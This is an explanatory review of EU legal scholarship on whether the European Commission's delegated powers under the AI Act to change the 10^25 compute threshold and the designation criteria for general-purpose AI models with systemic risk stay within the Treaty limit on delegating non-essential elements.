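# How EU law scholars judge the Commission's delegated powers over general-purpose AI

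## The Commission's powers and the Treaty limit on them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Most of its provisions concern AI systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Every provider of such a model must meet documentation and transparency requirements, and providers of models "with systemic risk" must also meet heavier ones.

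For most purposes, a numerical threshold separates the two groups. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can change that threshold without going back to Parliament and Council for a new law. It can also revise the criteria it uses to place individual models in the stricter tier. The EU Treaties permit this kind of delegation only for the "non-essential elements" of a law. Few legal scholars have examined whether the power to change the threshold falls within that limit. More have written about related parts of the Act or about delegation in general, so assessing this power depends heavily on how far their arguments apply to it.

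### Two routes into the stricter tier

Article 51 provides both routes. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change its wording.

One way for a model to enter the tier is to have "high impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. These are evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Because capabilities are hard to measure, especially before release, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them once its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. That is ten trillion trillion elementary calculations, such as single multiplications. The count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's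 articles. The recital describes computation as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold", and provides for adjusting it over time.

A fixed threshold will, over time, stop matching a definition based on the most advanced models. As developers use more computation, models that are far from the most advanced will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations. Better algorithms also mean that a model trained with less computation than the threshold can match one that was above it a year earlier. This is the practical case for letting some institution amend the figure quickly, whether or not it should be the Commission.

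The other route is designation, a Commission decision about one particular model. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first route, having regard to Annex XIII. Two online copies of that annex in its 2024 wording, Prighter's *Annex XIII* and SpringLex's *Annex XIII*, between them give seven criteria:

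- the number of parameters, meaning the values a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the data set
- the computation used for training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools
- reach in the internal market, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model
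- the number of registered end-users

The last two criteria are unrelated to a model's capability, so a popular but middling model could in principle enter the tier because of its reach. The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria, and Recital 111 refers only to an "overall assessment".

### What the tier costs and how a provider can contest it

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

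Article 55 sets out the additional duties. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), a newspaper report on the Commission's guidance, lists them as model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), the reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity against theft and misuse. The broadest is the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, stresses that these include risks to loosely defined public interests such as public health and "society as a whole", so a provider's compliance involves judgments about contested values.

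If a provider of a general-purpose model breaches its duties under the AI Act, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

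Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider whose model meets the first route's condition must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. If the arguments fall short, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the tier. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

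Providers of designated models follow a different procedure to have the designation lifted. They can request reassessment after six months at the earliest, giving objective, detailed and new reasons, and can request it again six months after a refusal. The Commission must take the request into account but can decide not to reassess the model.

### The powers, article by article

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models take several legal forms. A delegated act is a measure of general application that amends or supplements non-essential elements of a law. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for carrying out a law. Designation is an individual decision about one model. The table follows the AI Act as amended in July 2026. It relies on *Companion legislation*, a list kept by the Austrian telecommunications regulator RTR, for the evaluation power in Article 92, and on an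 online copy of the amended *Article 56* for the codes of practice.

| Article | Legal form | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| 51(3) | Delegated act | Amend the thresholds in Article 51(1) and (2), including 10^25; supplement benchmarks and indicators |
| 52(4) | Delegated act | Amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" the designation criteria |
| 53(5) | Delegated act | Detail how providers measure and calculate what they report under Annex XI |
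| 53(6) | Delegated act | Amend Annex XI (technical documentation) and Annex XII (information for companies building on the model) |
| 51(1)(b), 52(1) and 52(4) | Individual decision | Designate one model as posing systemic risk |
| 56(9) | Implementing act | Lay down common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no adequate code of practice exists |
| 92(6) | Implementing act | Set detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluating models |
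| 101(6) | Implementing act | Set procedure and safeguards for fines |

Until July 2026, the Commission could also use an implementing act to approve a code of practice, a document drawn up with the industry that providers can follow to show compliance. Approval gave the code general validity across the Union. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, removed this power. The new Article 56(6), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to assess whether the codes are adequate and publish its assessment. The amendment did not change Articles 51 to 55.

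The threshold power is worded differently from the other delegated powers. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This is formally a duty, but the Commission is the first to judge when a change is necessary. By mid-2026, it had used none of the four delegated powers.

### Article 290 and Article 291

*Recital 173* of the AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, names Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) as the basis of those four powers. The TFEU is one of the two treaties that set out what the EU institutions may do.

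Under Article 290, when a law delegates power, the essential elements of the area must be set out in the law itself. The law must also explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. These requirements are separate, so even a precisely defined delegation is invalid if it covers an essential element.

The AI Act's clauses meet the Treaty's demand for definition unevenly. Article 97 clearly sets the duration, granting the Commission all four powers for renewable five-year periods, with rights of revocation and objection for Parliament and Council. Article 51(3) states an aim, that thresholds should reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that would justify a change. Article 53(6) also ties changes to technological developments. Article 52(4) empowers the Commission to specify and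 update the designation criteria without any such tie, so the reader has to find the purpose in the rest of Article 52, the heading of Annex XIII and the recitals. Any problem with definition in Chapter V is therefore more likely to arise from Article 52(4) than from the threshold clause in Article 51(3).

Article 291 covers narrower powers. Member states normally carry out EU law, but where uniform conditions are needed, the law gives the Commission implementing powers. The Commission may then add detail on how to apply the law, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014) that the Commission may not amend or supplement the law, even in its non-essential elements. Changing a figure in Article 51 is an amendment on any ordinary reading. Article 290 therefore seems to be the only proper legal basis for the threshold power, which makes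 that power subject to the essential-elements limit.

Designation applies existing criteria to one model and changes no general rule, so it is not a delegated act and Article 290 does not govern it directly. Article 290 still matters indirectly, because the wider the criteria the Commission can write for itself under Article 52(4), the more discretion it has when it designates a model.

Committees of member state representatives supervise implementing acts, while Parliament and the Council each supervise delegated acts. Vosa (2015), in *Delegated or implementing acts*, points out that this gives the Commission a small but decisive advantage when it adopts delegated acts under Article 290. A simple majority of committee members can stop an implementing act if the committee delivers no opinion, but the Council needs a qualified majority to stop a delegated act. Governments therefore have a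 reason to prefer implementing acts, and they favoured them in the AI Act negotiations.

### How the threshold entered the text

The threshold entered the draft late in the negotiations. On 28 November 2023, before what was to be the final round of talks with Parliament, the Council's Presidency sent national ambassadors a note containing a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). In that text, the presumption began at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the adopted Act. Market reach was a separate ground for classification, presumed at 10,000 registered business users. The adopted Act moved that figure into Annex XIII, where it is one of seven criteria. The draft annex had only three: parameters or data, training cost, and performance benchmarks.

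The draft also let the Commission update the thresholds by implementing act. The Presidency listed this among six provisions whose legal form the Council and Parliament could not agree on. The Presidency intended to insist on implementing acts, which would involve member states more, but told the ambassadors that it would need to make some concessions to Parliament and asked where they could accept delegated acts.

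In the adopted Act, the Council kept implementing acts for the procedure on fines, the approval of codes of practice and the rules on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments). The Act omits the sixth item, on adapting the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems. The Council conceded delegated acts for the threshold and the designation criteria, and these two powers determine which models face the stricter rules.

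The note is limited evidence, because it records a bargain about who supervises the Commission and contains no analysis of whether the threshold is an essential element. But it suggests that both institutions saw these powers as worth fighting over, which fits poorly with the idea that the powers are purely clerical.

The draft probably also explains why Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" although paragraph 1 contains no figure. The November text referred to thresholds "in the paragraphs above", of which there were then two, and the plural seems to have stayed after one was removed. A more worrying reading is that "high impact capabilities" in paragraph 1 is itself a threshold that the Commission may rewrite. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act, because Article 3 defines the phrase and the delegation does not cover Article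 3.

### What counts as essential

The limit is older than Article 290. In *Köster* (1970), a case about agricultural markets, the Court accepted that the Council could leave detailed rules to a simpler procedure if it settled the "basic elements" by the Treaty procedure. In *Germany v Commission* (C-240/90, 1992), it treated as "essential" only provisions that give concrete shape to the fundamental guidelines of Community policy. This standard was generous to the executive, and the Court upheld the Commission's penalties for farmers who made irregular subsidy claims.

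The stricter test comes from *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), which the Court decided on 5 September 2012. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU law on crossing and guarding external borders, allowed additional measures on border surveillance if they supplemented only its non-essential elements. In 2010 the Council used this power to adopt a decision on sea operations coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The decision allowed border guards to stop, board, search and seize ships, apprehend the people on board, and take the ship or its passengers to a third country. It also covered rescue at sea and where to land those rescued. Parliament challenged the decision in court, arguing that such rules required legislation.

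The Court agreed and annulled the whole decision, but kept the rules in effect until new ones replaced them. It held that the legislature cannot delegate provisions requiring political choices that are its own responsibility. The legislature alone does not decide which provisions these are. The decision must rest on objective factors that a court can review, and must take account of the particular features of the field. The Court found the sea-border rules essential for two reasons. Granting coercive powers to border guards required weighing conflicting interests on the basis of several assessments, and the guards' powers could vary greatly depending on the outcome. The powers also allowed interference with the fundamental rights of the people intercepted that was serious enough to require the legislature's involvement.

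This dispute concerned the system of delegation before the Lisbon Treaty created Article 290 in 2009, but its reasoning also appears in later case law. Vosa traces the phrase about objective factors into the *Biocides* judgment of 2014 (C-427/12), where the Commission argued unsuccessfully that a power to set fees for an EU agency belonged under Article 290 rather than Article 291.

Merijn Chamon, a scholar of EU institutional law, was not persuaded that the Court had found a workable concept of essential elements. Chamon's 2013 case note on the sea-border judgment, in the *Common Market Law Review*, is titled *How the Concept of Essential Elements of a Legislative Act Continues to Elude the Court*. The judgment makes the complaint easy to understand. Almost every important rule weighs conflicting interests, including many rules that nobody would call essential. The Court also did not say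 how serious an interference with rights has to be, or whether either ground would have been enough alone.

This leaves a lot of room under Article 51(3). Moving the compute threshold changes which companies have duties under Article 55 and trades their costs against protection of the public, which seems like a weighing of interests. But Parliament and Council may have already done that weighing when they tied the tier to the most advanced models and left the Commission to keep a proxy up to date. The rights ground is harder to apply. A company that must evaluate its model and report incidents is in a very different position from a passenger whom border guards take off a boat, but a higher threshold could also remove some protection for people whose rights the model affects. The 2012 judgment concerned an intrusion by the authorities and does not resolve how to treat rights that lose protection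 when the Commission narrows a rule.

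## The argument that the Act delegates political choices

Andrea Palumbo, a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven, has made the most detailed constitutional argument against the way Chapter V regulates systemic risk. The article, in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, covers the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. Both laws require companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk under the Commission's supervision. Palumbo argues that this leaves companies and the Commission to make political choices that the Treaties reserve for the EU legislature. The article doesn't examine the Commission's power under Article 51(3) to change the compute threshold, so applying the argument to that power is an inference.

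### What only the legislature may decide

Palumbo draws on two lines of case law. The older one begins with *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme to even out scrap-metal prices. The Court accepted that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers, because a court can review their use against objective criteria. It rejected the delegation of wide discretion, because this would replace the authority's choices with the delegate's.

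The modern standard comes from *Short Selling* (C-270/12, 2014). The United Kingdom challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) in emergencies. The Court upheld the power because the law set conditions that a court could review. Palumbo draws on the judgment's emphasis on objective criteria. But the agency also kept a power to intervene directly in financial markets, so large economic consequences evidently don't make a power political by themselves.

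The other line of case law concerns essential elements and includes the sea-border judgment, C-355/10. In that judgment, the two grounds for finding a political choice were the weighing of interests and serious interference with rights. Palumbo adds that a choice may also be political if it gives concrete shape to a central objective of the policy, settles a disputed question, or concerns the EU's international relations. The field also matters, since the legislature has to decide more itself in border security than in agricultural policy. Palumbo admits that these criteria leave much uncertain, such as whether interference with some rights counts for more than interference with others.

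### From vague values to political discretion

It isn't obvious that a legal duty on a company counts as a delegation, and Article 290 TFEU concerns the Commission. Palumbo argues that the article also marks the boundary between legislative and non-legislative matters, which applies whoever receives the power. *Meroni* involved private bodies. Palumbo concedes that no Treaty provision expressly forbids delegating such tasks to private actors, but infers a prohibition from the legislature's exclusive right to make political choices.

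This step is probably the most open to dispute. The bodies in *Meroni* helped run a public scheme that bound other firms, whereas an AI company that assesses its own model is complying with a duty, as companies do under many laws with open-ended standards.

Palumbo's case therefore depends on what this particular duty requires. Risk rules for banks or chemicals mostly protect interests that regulators can quantify. Fundamental rights are harder to quantify, but legislation and case law have made their meaning fairly clear. Systemic-risk rules also protect public interests such as public security and, under the DSA, civic discourse, whose meaning has mostly been a matter of political debate. Palumbo (2026) points out in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which looks like a closed list, may be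 open-ended because it refers to "society as a whole". It could then cover long-term effects such as unemployment and inequality.

The provider is the first to decide what these interests mean, how to assess risks to them and how much protection is enough. Palumbo considers this discretion political, partly because courts have no objective standard for reviewing it and partly because these decisions supply most of the content of the law's central aim. For example, a provider could treat sustainability as a protected interest or leave it out, and the choice would affect what the law achieves. Palumbo adds that risk management turns political disagreements into technical ones, which makes it harder for people without the relevant expertise to object.

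The Commission shares this discretion because it alone supervises and enforces the duties. It can influence companies' choices in advance, through codes of practice and informal dialogue, or afterwards, through enforcement. Palumbo concludes that the arrangement is incompatible with EU constitutional law because the Commission isn't part of the EU legislature. In a shorter blog version, *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, Palumbo (2025) concludes only that the model "risks infringing" core principles of the Treaties. This more cautious conclusion seems easier to defend, because much depends on how companies and the Commission use their discretion in practice, and Palumbo calls for empirical research on this.

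### How well the argument fits AI models

The most persuasive examples come from the DSA. A lot of disinformation is legal, so a platform that removes or demotes it as a systemic risk has decided that a lawful post is harmful enough to justify limiting someone's freedom of expression. Large platforms already report restrictions on legal content among their risk-mitigation measures. Even here, Palumbo acknowledges a rival interpretation, under which the DSA doesn't allow the Commission to demand new restrictions on particular kinds of legal content.

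Palumbo makes a weaker claim about AI models, that a similar situation "cannot be excluded". Chatbots, like search engines, can help or hinder people looking for information, so a provider's safety measures could affect users' rights. But model providers don't police exchanges between users as platforms do. Palumbo also concedes that the Court has never ruled on political discretion in risk-based regulation, so the argument applies principles from other fields in abstract form.

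A closer example comes from the drafting of the AI Act's code of practice. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, describes how the third draft placed risks to fundamental rights among those for "potential consideration", apart from the selected risks that providers who followed the code had to consider. The drafters of a voluntary code were thus deciding whether a company must examine its model's effects on fundamental rights, which is the sort of contested choice that worries Palumbo.

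The main objection Palumbo considers is that the legislature conferred these powers itself. It described the risks and required mitigation measures to be reasonable, proportionate and mindful of fundamental rights. Palumbo replies that these terms are too flexible to settle much. Demoting disinformation, labelling it and leaving it alone could each count as appropriate, depending on how serious the company thinks the risk is.

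The reply shows that the law leaves companies a real choice, but not that courts are unable to review it, since they regularly apply proportionality to contested judgments. On the wording alone, though, the objection is weaker for the AI Act than for the DSA, because Article 35 of the DSA requires reasonable and proportionate measures, whereas Article 55 of the AI Act only requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

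### A law whose scope can move

Palumbo is mainly concerned with what happens once a company is in the stricter tier. In *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024) ask how far a law can leave its own scope open to change, a question closer to Article 51(3). Their draft is dated 26 January 2024 and relies on a leaked text dated three days earlier. They approach the Act through the sociology of law, where one school regards securing people's expectations as a main task of law.

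They describe the threshold power, which was then in Article 52a(3), alongside the Commission's power to amend the list of high-risk AI systems. Both powers let the Commission change who must follow the stricter rules, so developers who fall outside those rules today can't be certain they will stay outside. They also observe that the Court had not addressed whether the legislature had given the Commission too much power over a law's scope. They write that delegated and implementing acts move elected politicians further from defining the Act's material scope, which they call "arguably an essential element of any regulation".

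That remark, though very brief, is the closest thing in this literature to a direct Article 290 objection to the threshold power. It concerns delegated and implementing acts in general, and Larsson and colleagues don't test it against the Court's rulings on what counts as essential.

They think individual designation goes even further, because the Commission can place a single model in the tier even if its training computation is below the threshold. They find this discretion hard to reconcile with legal certainty and warn that at worst it comes close to retroactive lawmaking. They give an example from high-risk systems, where a company that didn't manage its data properly during development may be unable to meet the Act's data requirements afterwards. The example applies only partly to general-purpose models, since a provider can still run evaluations or improve security once a model is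 finished.

The authors object on democratic grounds that the Act gives unelected officials more power over definitions, in a Union that already faces complaints of a democratic deficit. But they don't think it "too likely" that the delegation goes beyond non-essential elements, which could lead the Court to annul the Act or parts of it. They give no reasons, and the remark follows a question about the definition of high-risk AI, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat Article 51(3).

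*Implications of regulating a moving target* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2026), a revised version of the 2024 draft, appeared in *Law, Innovation and Technology* in March 2026. The draft's abstract warned about reduced predictability. The new abstract adds a "problematic shift in powers" to the Commission and the standardisation organisations, and lists Commission decisions as a separate flexible mechanism. This criticism is sharper, but calling a shift of power problematic does not amount to finding it unlawful.

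Carey makes a more radical claim about predictability, that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty by turning it into a legal category. Because the standard for high-impact capabilities changes with the most advanced models, regulators can apply it only by looking back at existing models. Carey also objects that the compute threshold, though it appears firmer, relies on two false assumptions, that models below it pose no systemic risk and that risk grows with computation.

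Carey borrows an example from fisheries to show what can happen when a rule depends on unsettled science. EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned this approach because removing the large fish left a genetically poorer stock. The technical rule on mesh size therefore involved a judgment about which fish to protect.

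Carey concludes that the legislature postponed the real decision about systemic risk. If that were right, it would create a serious problem under Article 290. Carey notes the essential-elements limit on delegated acts but doesn't develop the point. The conclusion seems overstated, because Parliament and the Council did decide that the tier should cover the most capable models, and they set out what the providers of those models must do.

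### Applying the argument to Article 51(3)

Palumbo's article describes the thresholds as the line between ordinary and systemic risk, and says the legislature defined this "tipping point". It doesn't discuss the Commission's power to change the thresholds.

The two issues are largely independent. Any political discretion that Article 55 delegates would exist even if Parliament and the Council had fixed the threshold permanently. Article 51(3) could still give the Commission too much control over who has to comply if Article 55 is lawful.

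Palumbo's criteria give a mixed result for the threshold. The Commission must keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and a court could check a new figure against data on current models, so this power is easier to review than a duty to protect society as a whole. But the state of the art doesn't determine how far below the best model the tier should begin. Carey reports about twenty-five models above 10^25 operations in 2025 and sixty-three at the 10^24 level in December 2024. Setting the threshold at 10^24 would have more than doubled the number of models presumed to belong in the tier. Technical evidence can inform that choice, but someone still has to decide how many companies should bear the cost.

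How serious this is depends on what the Commission may amend, which in turn depends on how one reads Article 51(3). That provision refers to thresholds in paragraph 1, but in the text published by the European Commission, paragraph 1 contains only the "high impact capabilities" criterion and the rule on designation.

On a broad reading, the criterion is itself a threshold. The Commission could then stop comparing models with the most advanced ones and apply a lower standard instead, or perhaps a list of dangerous capabilities. This reading gives the words "paragraph 1" a function, and other parts of the Act offer it some support. Annex XIII, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions "state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality", meaning each kind of input and output. So in the Act a threshold can be a level of capability as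 well as an amount of computation. Under Recital 111, thresholds could also take into account the number of users a model may affect (European Commission).

On a narrow reading, the Commission can change only the figure in paragraph 2 and add benchmarks and indicators. The same recital also supports this reading, since it refers to adjusting "this threshold", in the singular. The purpose of the power fits too, because a criterion that refers to the most advanced models, unlike a fixed number, needs no amendment to reflect the state of the art.

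The drafting history also supports the narrow reading. Algolia's *Article 52a*, an online copy of another draft, gives 10^25 as its only figure but still uses the loose wording of the November 2023 text. Someone probably added the explicit mention of paragraph 1 when replacing that wording with paragraph numbers. Recital 111's remark about users may similarly be left over from when market reach had its own threshold.

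There is also a constitutional reason to prefer the narrow reading, because the broad one would let the Commission redefine the purpose of the stricter tier, which is very hard to describe as non-essential. Where the wording of legislation allows, EU courts interpret it to be compatible with the Treaties. The wording here allows the narrow reading, but only if the reference to paragraph 1 is treated as a drafting slip. An intermediate reading is also possible, under which the Commission could set capability scores for different kinds of model as benchmarks under paragraph 1 without changing the criterion itself.

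Scholars have used both readings without defending either. Larsson and colleagues describe a power to change the number of operations, yet they suggest that scope may be an essential element. Carey writes that the Commission can amend both the high-impact capabilities and the compute threshold, but doesn't discuss the greater constitutional problem this reading would raise. Palumbo doesn't discuss the wording. The article-by-article commentaries common in German legal publishing, which cover Article 51 separately, are the most likely source of a reasoned answer.

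If the narrow reading is correct, paragraph 1 also limits how far the Commission can move the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover models far less advanced than the leading ones would no longer be a plausible proxy for high-impact capabilities. A court could then annul the delegated act that set it and leave Article 51(3) in place.

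## The argument that the powers are technical and controlled

The narrow reading of Article 51(3) makes the delegation much easier to defend. If the Commission can only change the compute figure and add benchmarks and indicators, it updates how models are measured, while the EU legislature has kept the decision about what to measure. Defenders of the power have to build this argument themselves, partly from the structure of the Act and partly from work on AI governance that wasn't written to answer the Article 290 TFEU question.

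### What the legislature decided itself

Parliament and the Council created the two tiers, wrote the duties for each, and set the maximum fines. They also defined "high impact capabilities" and "systemic risk" in Article 3, which the Commission cannot amend. They left the Commission the power to change a number used as a proxy for capability.

The threshold has a limited legal effect because crossing it only creates a presumption. If the Commission lowers it, a provider newly brought in can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, though it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission raises it, a model below the new figure stays in the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it.

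The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes the Commission's task modestly, as updating thresholds so that they continue to single out "the most advanced models as the state of the art evolves". But it also says the Commission could introduce additional thresholds, which is a wider claim. Article 51(3) covers the thresholds "listed" in the article, and a new threshold based on something other than computation would be hard to describe as an update.

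*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler 2024), a paper on regulatory design, offers the best support for the idea that the legislature had already made the main choice. It distinguishes between thresholds that capture only models beyond the frontier, those that also capture models at the frontier, and those that reach below it. It put the frontier at the time of writing at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 and so targeted models beyond the frontier. The AI Act targets models at the frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

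Heim and Koessler think this definition refers to whichever models are the most advanced at the time. They reason that if the legislature had meant the most advanced models on a particular date, it would have named the date for legal certainty. On that reading, the threshold has to change as the most advanced models change, and the Commission is carrying out a decision made by Parliament and the Council when it updates the threshold.

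Legislators might not want to update the rules themselves because AI changes so quickly. Heim and Koessler reported that training computation had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or tenfold in roughly 20 months. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Even Larsson and colleagues, who worry about predictability, call flexibility "unavoidable" in a law on AI.

### Which way the threshold should move

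Heim and Koessler give reasons to doubt that the threshold is purely a measuring tool that a competent technician would know how to adjust. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also put capable models within reach of start-ups and academics, so an unchanged or lower threshold would burden more small developers and make supervision more expensive, which is a reason to raise it.

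Cheaper hardware changes who can afford to cross the threshold, but it does not change the capabilities of a model trained with that much computation. Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of "increased hardware efficiency" in Article 51(3) may reflect a misunderstanding.

Because the threshold is meant to follow the most advanced models, the Commission shouldn't lower it merely to keep covering a fixed level of capability as the leading models improve. But that aim doesn't determine how much weight the Commission should give to the burden on small developers, or whether it may consider that burden at all.

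Heim and Koessler also criticise Article 51(3) for ignoring improvements in the understanding of which models are dangerous and changes in society's ability to cope with them, both of which affect risk. This omission may make the clause worse policy, but it also narrows the delegated power, which may help the case that the delegation is lawful. If the Commission raised the threshold because it thought society had adapted to powerful models, it would be making a political judgment. Article 51(3) gives little support for that, since it refers to technological developments and the state of the art.

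### Fine-tuning or redesign

Scholars who welcome the power mostly assume it is lawful. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, write that the implementation stage allows the Commission to "fine-tune non-essential aspects of the legislation". They restate the Treaty's condition but do not argue that the compute threshold meets it.

Their argument is about good governance. They call a system robust if it can preserve its core functions, purposes and values by adapting to disruption. They consider adjustable thresholds essential for this, especially as developers learn to build powerful models with less computation. They mean "essential" in a practical sense, unrelated to its meaning in Article 290. Still, their idea of robustness fits the legal defence quite well, because a new threshold that keeps the tier aimed at the same kind of model preserves the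 legislature's purpose.

A similar assumption appears in a 2025 post criticising the code of practice on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog. The post warned against using the code to reshape the Act while bypassing democratic procedures. It contrasted the implementing act that the code then required with delegated acts, which can amend the law. This distinction is correct, but it doesn't establish which amendments a delegated act may make.

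A more ambitious view in the literature is that the Commission should use delegated acts to make the Act more risk-based. The compute threshold is an obvious candidate for revision, because risk also depends on how people use a model and how well its developer trained it, and some smaller models outperform larger ones. On this view, politics shaped the figure more than evidence did, because France and Germany lobbied to keep two domestic start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. The Commission could use real-world evidence to develop a better test, either adding benchmarks to the compute figure or replacing it with them.

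Letting the Commission replace the compute threshold may be sensible policy, but it is an awkward defence of the delegation. If 10^25 was a compromise over which companies should bear the stricter duties, replacing it reopens that compromise. The more freely the Commission can do this, the less its power resembles maintenance. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission "amend" thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks and indicators, which probably doesn't include abolishing the compute presumption, as the proposal would require.

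### A second condition for entering the tier

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, read the Act in a way that would give the Commission less discretion. On its face, Article 51(1) places a model in the systemic-risk tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. They argue that such capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because otherwise one of the most advanced models would count as systemically risky even if near-perfect safeguards prevented it from posing any such risk.

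On their reading, a model must also meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which they break into three elements. The risk must be significant, for example for public health or fundamental rights. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning into the products that other companies build on the model.

The second element matters most. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that a risk is "specific" only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. For instance, the risk of a model helping someone plan a biological attack would be systemic if the most advanced models gave substantially more help than older ones.

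If this is right, the compute threshold alone can't determine which models belong in the tier. If the Commission lowered it to 10^24, many more models would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but their providers could argue that these models posed no greater risks than ordinary ones. The Commission would have to answer by applying a definition it cannot rewrite. Designation would also become harder, because a popular model with middling capabilities could no longer enter the tier on its user numbers alone.

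Article 52(2) partly supports this reading, because it lets a provider show that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk. But the word "exceptionally" and the provider's burden of proof suggest that the legislature expected high-impact capabilities to be enough for classification in most cases. The definition of systemic risk is also a loose constraint, since it includes effects on "society as a whole", the phrase that troubles Palumbo.

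Hacker and colleagues mention Palumbo's constitutional concern but do not offer their reading as an answer to it. Some of their other arguments support the critics. They want the Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the thresholds that determine which providers have duties under Article 55. They argue that such thresholds can serve legitimate policy purposes, such as sparing smaller companies, drawing a clear line or concentrating enforcement. If the Commission may pursue those purposes when it changes the threshold, it is making policy choices as well as measuring risk.

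They also object to the moving frontier because a model can drop out of the tier when newer ones overtake it, even though its risks and uses haven't changed. The legislature chose this design, and on the narrow reading, the Commission couldn't fix the problem with a delegated act.

### How Parliament and the Council supervise the Commission

The rest of the defence is that Parliament and the Council supervise the Commission. Under Article 97, as published by the European Commission, the power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before that period ends, by about 1 November 2028. Parliament or the Council can oppose an extension until about 1 May 2029. If neither does, the power continues for another five years without a vote. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but delegated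 acts already in force remain valid.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. After adopting it, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council simultaneously, and they have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months. The normal period is two months, according to the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts*. Novelli and colleagues wrongly give two months for the AI Act too.

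Suppose the Commission adopts an act raising the threshold to 10^26 and notifies the European Parliament and the Council on 15 March 2027. They have until 15 June to object, or until 15 September if either asks for more time. If either objects, the act does not enter into force and the threshold stays at 10^25. If neither objects by the deadline, the act enters into force. It can enter into force earlier if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

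The required majorities are high. Article 290 requires a majority of Parliament's component members, which is 361 of 720 regardless of attendance. The Council needs a qualified majority, which for an objection means at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

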